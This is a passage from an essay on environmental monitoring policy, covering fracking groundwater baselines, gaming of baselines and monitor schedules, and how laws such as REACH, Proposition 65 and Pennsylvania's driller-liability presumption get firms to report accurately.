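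Measurement error matters more here than in a simple comparison because the formula combines four averages, each with its own error. If each average has a standard error of 0.5 milligrams and the errors are independent, the standard error of the effect is √(4 × 0.5²) = 1 milligram. If the estimated effect is also 1 milligram, the true effect could easily be zero. Sampling more wells would reduce the error, unless the same laboratory fault affects all the samples.

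### Broad surveys and tests around single wells

American regulators had a chance to set baselines when hydraulic fracturing spread in the 2000s. In her essay on the subject, Wiseman contrasts two kinds of baseline. The more useful one is a broad survey of water, air and soil at many places before an industry arrives. The other is a test that states require or encourage the driller to carry out around a single well.

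A broad survey can reveal regional changes, supply the distant control sites, and help later with pollution from farms or factories. But it is slow, and taxpayers usually pay for it. Wiseman thought there was still time for one in the Utica Shale, under Ohio and its neighbours, where companies had leased thousands of acres but drilled relatively little. She calls the well-by-well tests second-best, but they put the cost on the company that creates the risk and produce the reading most relevant to people living near the well. Michigan's version also requires a description of the soil and groundwater flow, which helps to predict how far a leak would travel.

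The great weakness of these state requirements is that they cover different substances and do not require the same laboratory techniques, so Wiseman expected that nobody would be able to combine the results into a national dataset. Many states had no such requirement. Companies developed most American sites without any baseline study, according to *Exposing Fracking to Sunlight*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology written mainly by staff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group.

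### Reusing 754,000 old samples

The US Geological Survey's search of existing datasets was a cheaper substitute for a new survey. According to *Water Quality Studied in Areas of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* (2012), the agency hoped to learn the current levels of dissolved salts, whether those levels had changed, and where the gaps in the data were. It did not expect to trace particular contaminants to particular sources.

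Of the 754,000 samples, 613,000 came from rivers and other surface water at 32,000 sites, or about 19 per site. Groundwater, which household wells draw on, accounted for 141,000 samples from 78,000 sites, an average of 1.8 per site. At least 15,000 of the groundwater sites therefore had just one sample, which is not enough to show whether levels have changed. The number of single-sample sites is probably much higher, because agencies tend to sample the same few wells repeatedly.

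Using records from 1970 to 2010, USGS scientists could assess long-term trends in only 16 per cent of the watersheds with unconventional oil and gas. They found no widespread, consistent trend in chloride or in electrical conductance, another sign of salt. This is mildly reassuring about large regional changes in those watersheds, but it provides very little evidence about the other 84 per cent. A watershed's average would also hardly change if a gas well ruined the water of a few households. Zack Bowen, who led the work, concluded that there were not enough data to assess effects over large areas.

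### The Arkansas study

In north-central Arkansas, gas companies began drilling the Fayetteville Shale in 2004 and had about 4,000 producing wells by April 2012. Residents complained about their water, but nobody took samples to check their complaints until the summer of 2010. Kresse, Warner and colleagues sampled 127 household wells in the second half of 2011 for *Shallow Groundwater Quality and Geochemistry in the Fayetteville Shale Gas-Production Area* (2012). They had no readings from these wells from before gas drilling, so they tried two other comparisons.

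One comparison was with old records from 43 wells in the region, sampled between 1951 and 1983. The median chloride level was 20 milligrams per litre in those records and 3.7 in 2011. It is more likely that the two sets of wells tap different rock than that seven years of gas drilling made the groundwater less salty. If so, the old figures are a poor baseline for the new ones.

The other comparison was between 94 wells less than two miles from a gas well and 33 wells farther away, in similar geology and terrain. Chloride levels did not differ noticeably (p = 0.71, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 71 per cent of the time). This comparison used only "after" values, like the one that gave the wrong answer of 4 in the methane example, so it would miss a real effect if the nearby wells had started out less salty.

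Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed some contamination. Suppose a household well started at 10 milligrams of chloride per litre, and a leak then replaced a tenth of its water with gas-field wastewater containing 2,500 milligrams per litre. The well would end up at about 250, which is 25 times its original level but within the range of the old records, whose highest value was 378.

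Despite the missing baseline, the study is decent evidence against large leaks of salty water into its 127 wells. The highest chloride reading in 2011 was 70. Even if a well had contained no chloride to begin with, wastewater with a chloride level of 2,500 could make up at most 2.8 per cent of its water (70 ÷ 2,500). Owners who were worried about their water were also the most likely to volunteer, which should have made problems easier to find. One of the researchers was Rob Jackson, whose group had linked methane to gas wells in Pennsylvania, so he is unlikely to have been reluctant to report the same thing in Arkansas.

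The evidence is weaker for contaminants other than salt. The team tested only 51 of the wells for methane. The highest reading was 28.5 milligrams per litre, more than in the Parker County well, but carbon isotopes suggested that this methane came from bacteria rather than the deep shale. The team did not test for the organic chemicals that drillers add to fracturing fluid. Arkansas's environmental department tested 51 household wells for volatile organic compounds in the same year and found none of the industry's additives. Groundwater also moves slowly, so some contamination may not have reached the wells by 2011.

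### What EPA could not conclude

In its final assessment of December 2016, EPA could not estimate how often fracturing affects drinking water. It also could not fully describe how serious the effects are, partly because it lacked data from before and after fracturing. Individual complaints were also hard to resolve. The agency says that in Parker County, Dimock in Pennsylvania and the Raton Basin in Colorado, fracturing was one of several possible causes, and only a thorough investigation could narrow them down.

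Surface spills were easier to study, because someone can see a spill without knowing what the water was like before. EPA used state and company records to describe 151 spills of fracturing fluid or additives in 11 states between 2006 and 2012. The median spill was 420 gallons, and 13 spills reached a stream or other surface water. But hardly anyone had monitored groundwater after such spills, so the agency knew little about how much they had damaged it.

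The missing data also forced EPA to withdraw its most quoted finding, the 2015 draft's statement that it had found no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water. EPA removed the statement after comments from its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, because the agency's scientists could not support it with numbers. EPA was right to do so, because when few people have measured a change, a lack of evidence for it is to be expected whether or not it happened. The data are also too thin to support campaigners' claims that contamination is widespread. EPA could still list the conditions that make harm more likely, such as injecting fluid into a badly built well, because this requires understanding how leaks happen but not counting them.

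EPA had planned to fill part of the gap itself with case studies in which researchers would sample before, during and after a company fractured a well. None took place, because the agency could not find a location that met the scientific requirements and also suited its partners' business needs. This is a drawback of relying on volunteers for a baseline, because the company has to commit to a location and delay its schedule for a result that may count against it.

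Landowners bear much of the harm when no one tests their water before drilling. King (2016), in *We Need a Fracking Baseline*, writes that landowners can often prove in court that chemicals from oil and gas production have reached their water, but routinely fail to prove that fracturing put them there. He wants Louisiana to require tests before drilling, partly because the results would also clear companies that did nothing wrong. Such tests also make regulators' answers to complaints more useful. Cranch and colleagues read more than 450 letters in which Pennsylvania's environmental department told landowners the outcome of their complaints. The clearest letters compared the new results with a test from before drilling and explained any differences. In others, the department said that it did not have enough information to decide.

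### How baselines go wrong

A baseline may be set too late to show the full loss. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among his colleagues, in which each generation took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured losses from there. Suppose a stock of 100 falls by 30 per cent during each of three careers, to 70, then 49, then about 34. Each generation reports a loss of 30 per cent, even though the total loss is 66 per cent. This can happen even when everyone is careful and honest. To detect the problem, somebody has to compare the date of the baseline with the date the activity began, or find older evidence such as logbooks. In American drilling regions the activity may have begun long ago, since companies there have drilled more than 4 million oil and gas wells over some 150 years.

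A baseline may omit the substance that later matters, as the old samples in the USGS search did with many fracturing chemicals. Choosing what to test for is still difficult, because EPA counted 1,084 chemicals in fracturing fluids. Each well used between 4 and 28, and no chemical was used in all of them. Companies withheld the name of at least one chemical as confidential at more than 70 per cent of the wells in a national registry, and a later count put the figure at 92 per cent. A household can't test for a chemical whose name it doesn't know. Even a well-known additive can be left out. Wyoming's long list of required tests does not include methanol, the most common additive, which was used at 72 per cent of wells. That may be defensible, because methanol breaks down quickly in groundwater and a test might come too late to find it.

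An agency can find such omissions early if, every year or so, it compares the list of baseline substances with the list of substances firms actually use. Each new substance needs its own dated baseline. Laboratories can also freeze part of each original sample for tests that nobody has thought of yet, though this works only for substances that keep well in storage, which rules out methane because it escapes.

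A firm may inflate its baseline because its performance will be judged against it. There is a well-documented case from carbon trading. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories could earn tradable credits for destroying HFC-23. The number of credits depended on a counterfactual baseline, the amount of gas a factory would otherwise have released.

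An imaginary factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and produces 2 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, or 200 tonnes a year. If it runs its process less carefully and the rate rises to 3 in 100, it has 300 tonnes to destroy. Each tonne destroyed was worth 11,700 credits at the official conversion rate, so the extra 100 tonnes would earn 1.17 million credits without any benefit to the climate. The scheme's designers foresaw this and set limits based on past production. But in a 2015 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that every project they studied in Russia that destroyed HFC-23 or another industrial gas, SF6, had raised its waste to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the increase.

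The sign of inflation in the Russian data was a jump in waste when it became profitable. Investigators can look for a rise just before a baseline period or a fall just after it, and for factories whose figures are unusual compared with those of similar factories elsewhere.

Gas drillers have a similar motive. In a state such as Pennsylvania, where the law presumes that a driller caused contamination near its well, a high methane reading from before drilling could greatly help the company defend itself. The company could get one without falsifying anything, by sampling in the season when methane is highest or choosing the worst of the eligible water wells. Wyoming limits this by requiring operators to submit their choice of wells for approval. Illinois requires an independent party to take the samples and an independent laboratory to analyse them. Because landowners have the opposite motive,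 it makes sense to keep both sides from handling the samples.

Finally, the method may change midway. A new laboratory or instrument may read slightly higher than the old one, and the difference then looks like a change in the water. The sign is a jump at all sites on the date of the switch, including control sites where nothing else happened. Controls can remove some of the damage. Suppose that in the methane example the new instrument adds 1 milligram to every later reading:

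(8 − 5) − (4 − 2) = 1

The error cancels out and the effect is still 1. But if the new instrument reads 10 per cent too high, the later readings become 7.7 and 3.3:

(7.7 − 5) − (3.3 − 2) = 1.4

The estimated effect has grown by 40 per cent even though the water has not changed. To avoid this, laboratories can run both methods on the same samples for a while and work out a conversion. They can also check their results against each other's. The USGS organises a comparison twice a year in which laboratories analyse the same reference sample.

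### What a late baseline can still do

Most regulators who read about baselines will have missed the best time to take one, in which case the next best time is usually now. Suppose methane near a gas field rose from 1 to 5 units before anyone took a sample, then from 5 to 7. A baseline taken at 5 would show only the later rise of 2, not the earlier rise of 4. With control sites, an analyst could also estimate how much of the later rise was due to drilling.

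In a growing industry, a survey done too late to give a baseline for existing sites can still give one for future sites. A 2011 survey of Arkansas came too late for families beside existing gas wells, but in time for families beside wells not yet drilled. Such a survey may also supply controls, but some will become unsuitable as drilling spreads, so its designers should include more than they need.

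A late baseline also lets a regulator compare methane levels before and after a company shuts a well or repairs its cement. If methane then falls nearby but not at distant sites, that is evidence that the well was responsible. This evidence is weaker than a reading from before drilling, because gas already in an aquifer may linger for years after a leak has stopped, and the regulator may wait a long time for an answer.

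None of this recovers the original level. Old records, isotopes and residents' memories can narrow down what it was, but people can still dispute it, as they did in Parker County. The label on a late baseline should therefore give its date and describe what had already happened at the site. Otherwise somebody will eventually treat the 5 as natural and propose cleaning the water only to that level.

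## Writing a reporting duty that firms have reason to fulfil

Regulators can rarely take all the measurements they need, so much of the data has to come from firms. A law that only orders firms to report will get some data from the honest and well-organised ones. What the others send depends on details that a drafter may settle in a few lines, such as which firms the law covers and what happens to a firm that sends nothing.

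### The drafter's choices

A drafter can find answers to most questions in the rules of the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of American factory pollution. As Karkkainen describes them, the rules require businesses with ten or more employees in listed industries to report each year how many pounds of some 650 toxic substances they released. They use standard forms, units and definitions, and each site has an identifying number and map coordinates.

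The duty to report should usually fall on whoever can get the information at the lowest cost, which for a chemical is its maker. Extending the duty to suppliers and contractors gives a fuller picture, but the same release may be reported twice. If only the maker has to report, it can avoid reporting its most polluting step by giving it to a contractor, so the rule should make the operator of a site responsible for everything that happens there.

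Lowering the reporting threshold covers more small sources but adds paperwork. Wherever the threshold is set, some firms will try to stay just below it. If a duty starts at 100 tonnes a year, a company that makes 120 tonnes can split production between two subsidiaries. A rule that adds up the output of companies under common ownership prevents this.

Choosing which facts firms must report is harder. Narrow questions produce comparable figures, but firms may improve the figure without reducing the risk. The Toxics Release Inventory counts pounds, although one listed substance may be a thousand times as toxic as another. If a factory releases 10 pounds of the more toxic substance instead of 1,000 pounds of the other, its reported releases fall by 99 per cent, but its releases weighted by toxicity rise tenfold. Broad questions ("report any significant risk") make this less likely, but they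 let each firm decide what counts as significant and reward firms that avoid looking for risks. A short list of exact measurements, plus a duty to report serious unexpected risks, covers more than either would alone.

Annual reports show trends, but they come too late to help regulators respond to a spill. Notice after each event is faster, but firms can delay it by arguing about when they discovered the event. The rule can count the deadline from when any employee first learns of the event, rather than from when lawyers finish their review.

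Standard forms let an agency add up and compare answers. Free text lets firms report things that the drafters did not anticipate, but a firm can also hide an awkward fact in it. Most drafters will want a standard form with a short space for comments.

Reports can go to the regulator alone or to the public as well. Publishing them lets neighbours, investors and researchers check for errors. Firms are likely to be franker in confidential reports, particularly about mistakes. If the law lets firms mark material as secret without consequence, many will mark nearly everything.

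### What silence has to cost

The penalty matters most where a firm would rather not know what a test would show. The solvent manufacturer in the earlier example will test only if not testing costs it more than $4.2 million. Lawmakers can impose that cost in several ways.

The simplest approach is to require testing and fine firms that don't comply. If a firm has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $42 million to give it reason to comply, which may be more than the firm owns or a court will impose. Some violations are easy to detect, so a smaller fine can deter them. An agency with a list of the firms it regulates can see at once which have filed nothing, but it has much more trouble finding a firm that left one study out of its report.

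Requiring approval before marketing gives firms a reason to test, because they can't sell a product without data. This works especially well for new products. A firm that gets a bad result can drop the product, so it risks only the $1 million for the test. With a 90 per cent chance of a clean result, it will test if a safe product would earn more than about $1.1 million (1 ÷ 0.9). For a product already on sale, a bad result may bring costs that the firm can't avoid by withdrawing the product, such as cleaning up old waste. If those costs are the $50 million in the example, the firm tests only if staying on the market is worth more than $4.2 million. Otherwise it withdraws the product, even though the product is probably safe. Approval also requires officials to read every application, which delays sales.

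A penalty default lets a firm that hasn't tested its products keep selling them, but on worse terms. Karkkainen's best example is California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. Businesses must give a clear and reasonable warning to anyone they expose to a chemical that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Those that don't face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A factory that pollutes the air can't easily tell whom it has exposed, or whether a jury will accept its warnings as adequate.

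But the law requires no warning where the exposure poses no significant risk, and the state can set a safe level for each chemical. Firms therefore wanted the state to set these levels quickly and supplied toxicity studies to help. California soon had levels for nearly 300 chemicals, and by 1997 nobody had challenged one in court. Federal agencies, whose limits industry had reason to resist, worked far more slowly.

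Proposition 65 has less effect where a warning costs a business little. A shop can put up a sign without learning anything about its products, and such signs are common throughout California. The law also gives firms no reason to test chemicals that the state has not listed, so it has produced much more information about safe levels of known hazards than about which other chemicals are hazardous. Business opposition has defeated attempts to copy it in other states.

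### Pennsylvania's presumption against drillers

Pennsylvania uses liability for the same purpose. Since 1984, its law has presumed that a driller caused any pollution of a water supply within 1,000 feet of its well and within six months of drilling. In 2012, the legislature extended these limits for unconventional wells, which include most fractured ones, to 12 months and 2,500 feet, a radius that covers 6.25 times the area.

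The company can escape liability by proving one of several defences, as Segarnick (2016) explains in *Pre-Drilling Groundwater Quality Testing and the Rebuttable Presumption of Liability*. It can show that the pollution was there before it drilled, that something else caused the pollution, that the pollution falls outside the limits of distance and time, or that the landowner refused to let it test. Merrill and Schizer (2015), in *The Shale Oil and Gas Revolution, Hydraulic Fracturing, and Water Contamination*, suggest that an owner might refuse out of a wish for privacy or fear of having to tell a buyer about a bad result. A company that wants to rely on an earlier test must have used an independent certified laboratory.

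The presumption gives the company a reason to test by changing how a test can help it, though no rule here requires testing. Suppose a household finds gas in its water shortly after a company has drilled nearby.

| Water before drilling | Effect of an earlier test without the presumption | Effect of an earlier test with the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Already contained gas | Little, because the household could hardly prove its case anyway | Clears a company that would otherwise probably pay |
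| Clean | Gives the household its best evidence | Little, because the company would probably pay anyway |

A test is more likely to hurt the company than to help it, but the presumption reverses this. If a test costs $1,000 and a claim costs $100,000, testing then pays whenever the chance of a claim over gas that was already there is above 1 per cent.

Companies seem to have responded to the presumption. The Susquehanna County survey had samples from 1,701 water wells taken before drilling, although the state relied on the presumption and did not require such tests. Some companies may have tested for other reasons, such as fear of bad publicity.

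The presumption has also helped landowners in court. In a 2014 case against Southwestern Energy, a family said its water had turned black right after drilling. The company argued that the family needed an expert to prove the cause. The federal court let the claim go forward without one because the company had offered no evidence to rebut the presumption. Segarnick found no groundwater case that had reached a final decision, so it was still unclear how much the presumption would help at trial.

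Its limits leave gaps. *25 Pa. Code § 78a.51*, a state regulation, excludes pollution from building the well site. The distance limit is measured from the vertical part of the well, although the horizontal part may extend thousands of feet further. Measuring from the vertical part makes some sense, because it passes through the fresh water and is the likelier route for a leak. The time limit is harder to defend, because contamination can take years to arrive. Illinois allows 30 months and North Carolina sets no limit. Outside the limits, the landowner again bears the burden of proof. Under draft guidance from the state's Department of Environmental Protection (Pennsylvania DEP, 2018), if nobody can establish a cause, the department will tell the owner either that drilling did not affect the water or that the evidence is insufficient.

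Keith Hall, a law professor at Louisiana State University, objects to such presumptions because lawmakers normally use them where the presumed fact is almost always true, and fracturing itself rarely contaminates groundwater. Segarnick replies that drillers also spill wastewater and build leaky wells, and that a company should answer for all its activities. She is right about that, but she also thinks drilling is probably almost always the cause of contamination within the limits the law sets. This is hard to believe for methane, since about 3.4 per cent of the Susquehanna water wells had methane above the state's action level before the company drilled the planned gas well nearby.

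A better defence of the presumption is that it does not have to be accurate. If gas was already present nearby, a company can protect itself with a cheap test before drilling, so a wrong presumption need do it little harm. The presumption is much less fair if the test is expensive or the law changes after drilling.

Hall would prefer to require tests and to presume liability only against companies that skip them. Segarnick thinks this would give the same result as Pennsylvania's rule, which is true where nobody has tested. The rules differ when a company tests, finds clean water, and then drills, and gas appears a month later. The household would have to prove under Hall's rule that drilling was the cause, whereas Pennsylvania's rule requires the company to prove that it was not. Merrill and Schizer add that relying on liability at all is difficult because the company may be unable to pay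 by the time anyone finds the pollution.

### REACH: no data, no market

The European Union applied the approval device to chemicals through REACH (the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in force since 2007. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. The company may not sell the substance without a registration. The required data increase with the tonnage. The law covers old chemicals as well as new ones, which makes it much more ambitious than a scheme for new products, because most of the untested chemicals were already on sale.

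Companies had about ten years to register existing substances. By the last deadline, in May 2018, ECHA had nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*. The number of substances is smaller, because several companies can register the same one. Even so, European officials had learned who made thousands of chemicals and what those makers knew about them, neither of which any official had known before.

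The dossiers had many gaps. In 2016 ECHA made 183 new compliance checks and sent 168 requests for missing information (Citeline, *ECHA Report*, 2017). In 2021 it needed more data for 93 per cent of the dossiers it checked in full (Kennedys, *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers*). In 2024 it made 313 checks and sent 208 decisions requesting data (National Law Review).

These figures exaggerate the problem because ECHA looks for dossiers that may have gaps. Two German agencies checked dossiers at random and classed 24 per cent as non-compliant, according to *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* by Assent, a company that sells compliance services. The German figure is an average, and if it was taken over separate items of data, such as cancer or harm to fish, it may be closer to ECHA's than it looks. If a dossier had six such items, each with an independent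 24 per cent chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.76⁶ ≈ 81 per cent.

Firms usually filled the gaps when ECHA insisted. ECHA reported that 1,235 (86 per cent) of the 1,442 evaluations it completed in roughly its first ten years of checks ended with compliant information. This suggests that many firms could have supplied the data at the start.

Firms have an incentive to wait if the only penalty for omitting a test is an order to run it. Suppose a test costs €1 million and a company that omits it has a 30 per cent chance of being checked. Omitting the test then costs the company €300,000 on average, and it pays later. In principle, a firm with inadequate data can lose its right to sell. But if officials nearly always give it another chance, the rule comes closer to requiring only that it submit a dossier, even an inadequate one. The law originally required ECHA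 to check only 5 per cent of dossiers in each tonnage band. ECHA later set a much higher target, and by the end of 2025 it had checked more than 30 per cent of the substances that firms had registered before 2019 at 100 tonnes a year or more, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026).

Karkkainen warned in 2008 that ECHA might struggle with the volume of dossiers and that a one-off review would give firms little reason to keep learning. Both worries were justified. In 2019, ECHA found that 55 per cent of companies had no system for updating their dossiers and 18 per cent were breaking the duty to update, according to the Food Packaging Forum. The same problem appears in ECHA's latest five-yearly report, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), although the EU Transition Pathways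 site notes that dossier quality has improved. A registration that expired after, say, five years would give firms a reason to update it, but would also create more work for ECHA.

Britain's version of REACH, set up after the country left the EU, shows how a long transition can weaken a reporting duty. Most of the dossiers that firms had submitted under it by the end of 2025 contained little data because transitional rules still allowed this, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* from HSE, the British safety regulator.

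### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

A firm often knows that it has broken a rule when the regulator does not. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a regulator can learn of such violations without weakening deterrence.

Suppose the fine for a spill is $1 million and inspectors check one firm in ten. A firm that spills and stays silent expects to pay 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000. If the regulator lowers the fine to just under $100,000 for any firm that reports its own spill, reporting costs slightly less than staying silent, so firms report. A spill still costs a firm about $100,000 on average, so firms have almost the same reason to avoid spills as before.

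The regulator saves money because it need not inspect firms that report their own spills. If 300 of 1,000 firms report spills, it inspects a tenth of the other 700, or 70 firms instead of 100. At $5,000 an inspection, it saves $150,000. Firms that dislike risk also gain, since they pay a known amount instead of facing a possible fine ten times as large.

In general, if p is the chance of an inspection and s is the full fine, a firm reports when the reduced fine for reporting, r, is no more than p × s. Inspections therefore have to continue, because if p falls to zero, no firm will report when doing so carries any fine. For deliberate violations, r should not be far below p × s, because firms could then break the rule and report it for a small fine.

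The result assumes that firms know whether they have spilled. Suppose a firm has a 30 per cent chance of having spilled without noticing, and an internal audit costs $20,000. If it doesn't audit, it expects to pay 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000. If it audits and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $20,000 plus 0.3 × r. Auditing therefore saves it money only if r is below about $33,000. Leniency that is enough to make a firm report a spill it knows about may be too small to make it audit for spills it hasn't noticed.

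Under its audit policy, EPA can waive the punitive part of a penalty for violations that a firm finds, reports promptly and corrects. The agency can still recover what the firm saved by breaking the rule, so that violations do not become profitable.

### How pilots report their mistakes

The best-known working example comes from American aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

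The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it still runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the names, return a slip that proves the person reported, and put the account in a public database. They have received more than two million reports.

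A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. FAA rules bar officials from using the report itself as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime, and NASA does not give reports of accidents or crimes the same protection as other reports.

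This is very lenient by Kaplow and Shavell's formula, since the pilot pays nothing. But fines do little to deter unintentional mistakes, and pilots already have an excellent reason to avoid crashes. For a factory that saves money by polluting, however, the same leniency might make pollution cheaper.

The reports also can't serve as a baseline. If reports of an error double in a year, pilots may be making it twice as often, or they may have heard that the FAA is punishing it and want protection. The system is good at finding hazards, but regulators need other data to measure how common they are.

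### Employees who report their employer

If a firm hides something, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. Ships that call at American ports, for example, must carry a record of how they dispose of oily waste. Some engineers pump the waste overboard through a hidden pipe and write false entries in the record. An inspector may see nothing wrong with the entries, but a crew member can photograph the pipe. Under American law, a court can give up to half the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction.

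Protecting employees who report violations from dismissal is more common than rewarding them, but the protection is often weak. Several federal environmental laws give an employee only 30 days to complain of retaliation, which may pass before the employee has found a lawyer. A reward helps someone who expects never to work in the industry again. But it may also tempt people to wait until the violation would bring a large fine, or to make weak accusations, so officials need the means to sort good claims from bad ones.

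An employee can reveal a hidden test result only if someone ran the test, so whistleblower rules work best alongside a duty to test or to keep records. With the ships, the false record is often what prosecutors can prove, because the dumping may have happened outside American waters.

### Cost, secrecy and self-incrimination

Small firms can fairly complain that reporting costs them a larger share of their revenue. A report that costs $20,000 to prepare uses 4 per cent of the revenue of a firm that earns $500,000, but only 0.02 per cent for one that earns $100 million. However, exempting small firms can leave a large gap in the data. If 900 workshops release one tonne of pollution each and ten factories release 200 tonnes each, exempting the workshops eliminates 99 per cent of the reports but leaves 31 per cent of the pollution unreported. The agency could instead survey a random sample of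 90 workshops every year and use the results to estimate releases from the rest.

Sharing the work also makes a reporting duty easier to fulfil. Under REACH, companies that register the same substance are expected to submit data jointly, which spreads the cost of each test. ChemLinked reports that in 2025 ECHA examined 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of joint submissions and found nearly all of them non-compliant. The sample is tiny, and the companies that opted out may have been unusual to begin with.

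Trade secrets are a stronger objection where a firm's formula is what it sells. But a regulator can receive the full formula and publish less, such as a chemical's family instead of its name. The drafter should make secrecy take effort to claim and keep. Since 2016, American chemicals law has required companies to justify most confidentiality claims, and protection generally lapses after ten years unless they renew the claim. Without such rules, secrecy becomes common, as it did among the fracturing companies that withheld at least one chemical's name at most wells. Safety studies deserve less protection than formulas, because people exposed to a chemical need the results. A rival could use an expensive study to get its own approval, but the law can make the rival pay a share of the cost.

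Firms also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Under the federal law on hazardous waste sites and spills, a person who fails to report a release can go to prison. But the law also bars prosecutors from using the notice, or information they obtained by exploiting it, in a criminal case against the person who reported, except one for perjury or a false statement. This seems a sensible compromise. The protection covers only criminal cases, so neighbours can still sue, and prosecutors can still use evidence they found independently of the notice. Wider immunity would bring in more reports, but it could deprive injured people of the only proof they have.

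### The Paperwork Reduction Act

Even when firms are willing to report, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 can delay American regulators. A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, even in a voluntary survey. It normally has to publish its plan for 60 days of comment, then allow another 30 days while the budget office reviews it. Approval lasts at most three years. If the agency skips these steps, nobody can be punished for refusing to answer.

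The purpose of the review is reasonable, since the officials who require forms do not spend hours filling them in. The review can also reveal that another agency already holds the data. But months of delay are a serious problem when an industry is growing quickly, because a baseline becomes less useful with each month that passes.

Agencies sometimes question only nine companies, because questions to ten or more generally need the budget office's approval. In September 2010 EPA sent questions about chemicals and practices to nine fracturing companies for its drinking-water study. Eight agreed to answer, and EPA had to subpoena the ninth, Halliburton. Nine companies may cover most of a concentrated industry, but they are a poor sample of one with thousands of small operators. The budget office's rules also presume that questions to all or most of an industry reach ten or more companies, even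 if the industry has fewer. Investigations of particular companies are generally exempt, but an agency can't run a regular survey that way. For a regular reporting duty, it is safer to seek approval while drafting the rule or to ask Congress for a statutory exemption.

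## Checking whether reports are true and whether they change anything

A firm can file every form on time and still give the regulator false figures, and even accurate figures may not change how much anyone pollutes. Accuracy is easier to test than effect, because it mostly takes a second measurement by someone with no stake in the result. To find out whether reporting changed anything, an analyst also needs a baseline and an estimate of what would have happened without the reporting duty.

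### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose the client. Wrongly reporting compliance carries little risk for the auditor if nobody repeats the measurement.

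In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, factories could not choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

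The team also repeated readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

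Because chance decided which factories got the new system, this is unusually good evidence that better auditing can reduce pollution. The changes came as a package, so it is less clear which mattered most, but each seems to address a different problem. Suppose an auditor earns $500 per audit and hopes for ten more from the same client. Reporting a violation puts $5,000 at risk under the old system and nothing when auditors are assigned at random. Random assignment still gives the auditor no reason to take real readings, since inventing a figure is cheaper than measuring one. A few repeat readings deal with that problem. If a fifth of an auditor's readings are false, ten random checks have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one.

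A permanent scheme would also need a permanent source of money for the central pool, such as a levy on the factories, which would fund the audits without any firm paying its own auditor. Auditors whom AI developers choose and pay would face the same temptation as those in Gujarat.

### Air monitors that run on a timetable

A report can also mislead even when every reading in it is correct. Many American particulate monitors draw air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory then weighs the filter. Daily sampling is expensive, so many sites sample once every six days, on a calendar that EPA publishes in advance.

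Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare haze on monitored and unmonitored days around monitors that run one day in six. Haze was about 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. Weekends can't explain the difference, because the monitored days fall on each day of the week in turn. The gap was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate temporary cuts in pollution.

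The average gap is small. If pollution is 100 on monitored days and 101.6 on the other five, the true average is

(100 + 5 × 101.6) ÷ 6 ≈ 101.3

so the monitors understate it by about 1.3 per cent. That matters mostly for cities close to the limit. If the limit is 12 units and the monitors show 11.9, the true average is about 12.06 and the city should fail. (Satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so the gap in the air people breathe may be somewhat different.)

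EPA could remove the incentive by choosing the days at random and keeping them secret, which would take the same number of filters. However, the local agencies that run many of the monitors would have to know when to change the filter, and some of them answer to governments that want the city to meet the standard. Continuous monitors avoid this problem but cost more to buy.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

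Inspectors cannot repeat a measurement when a declaration covers events from before they arrived, but they can check whether the declaration fits the physical traces those events left.

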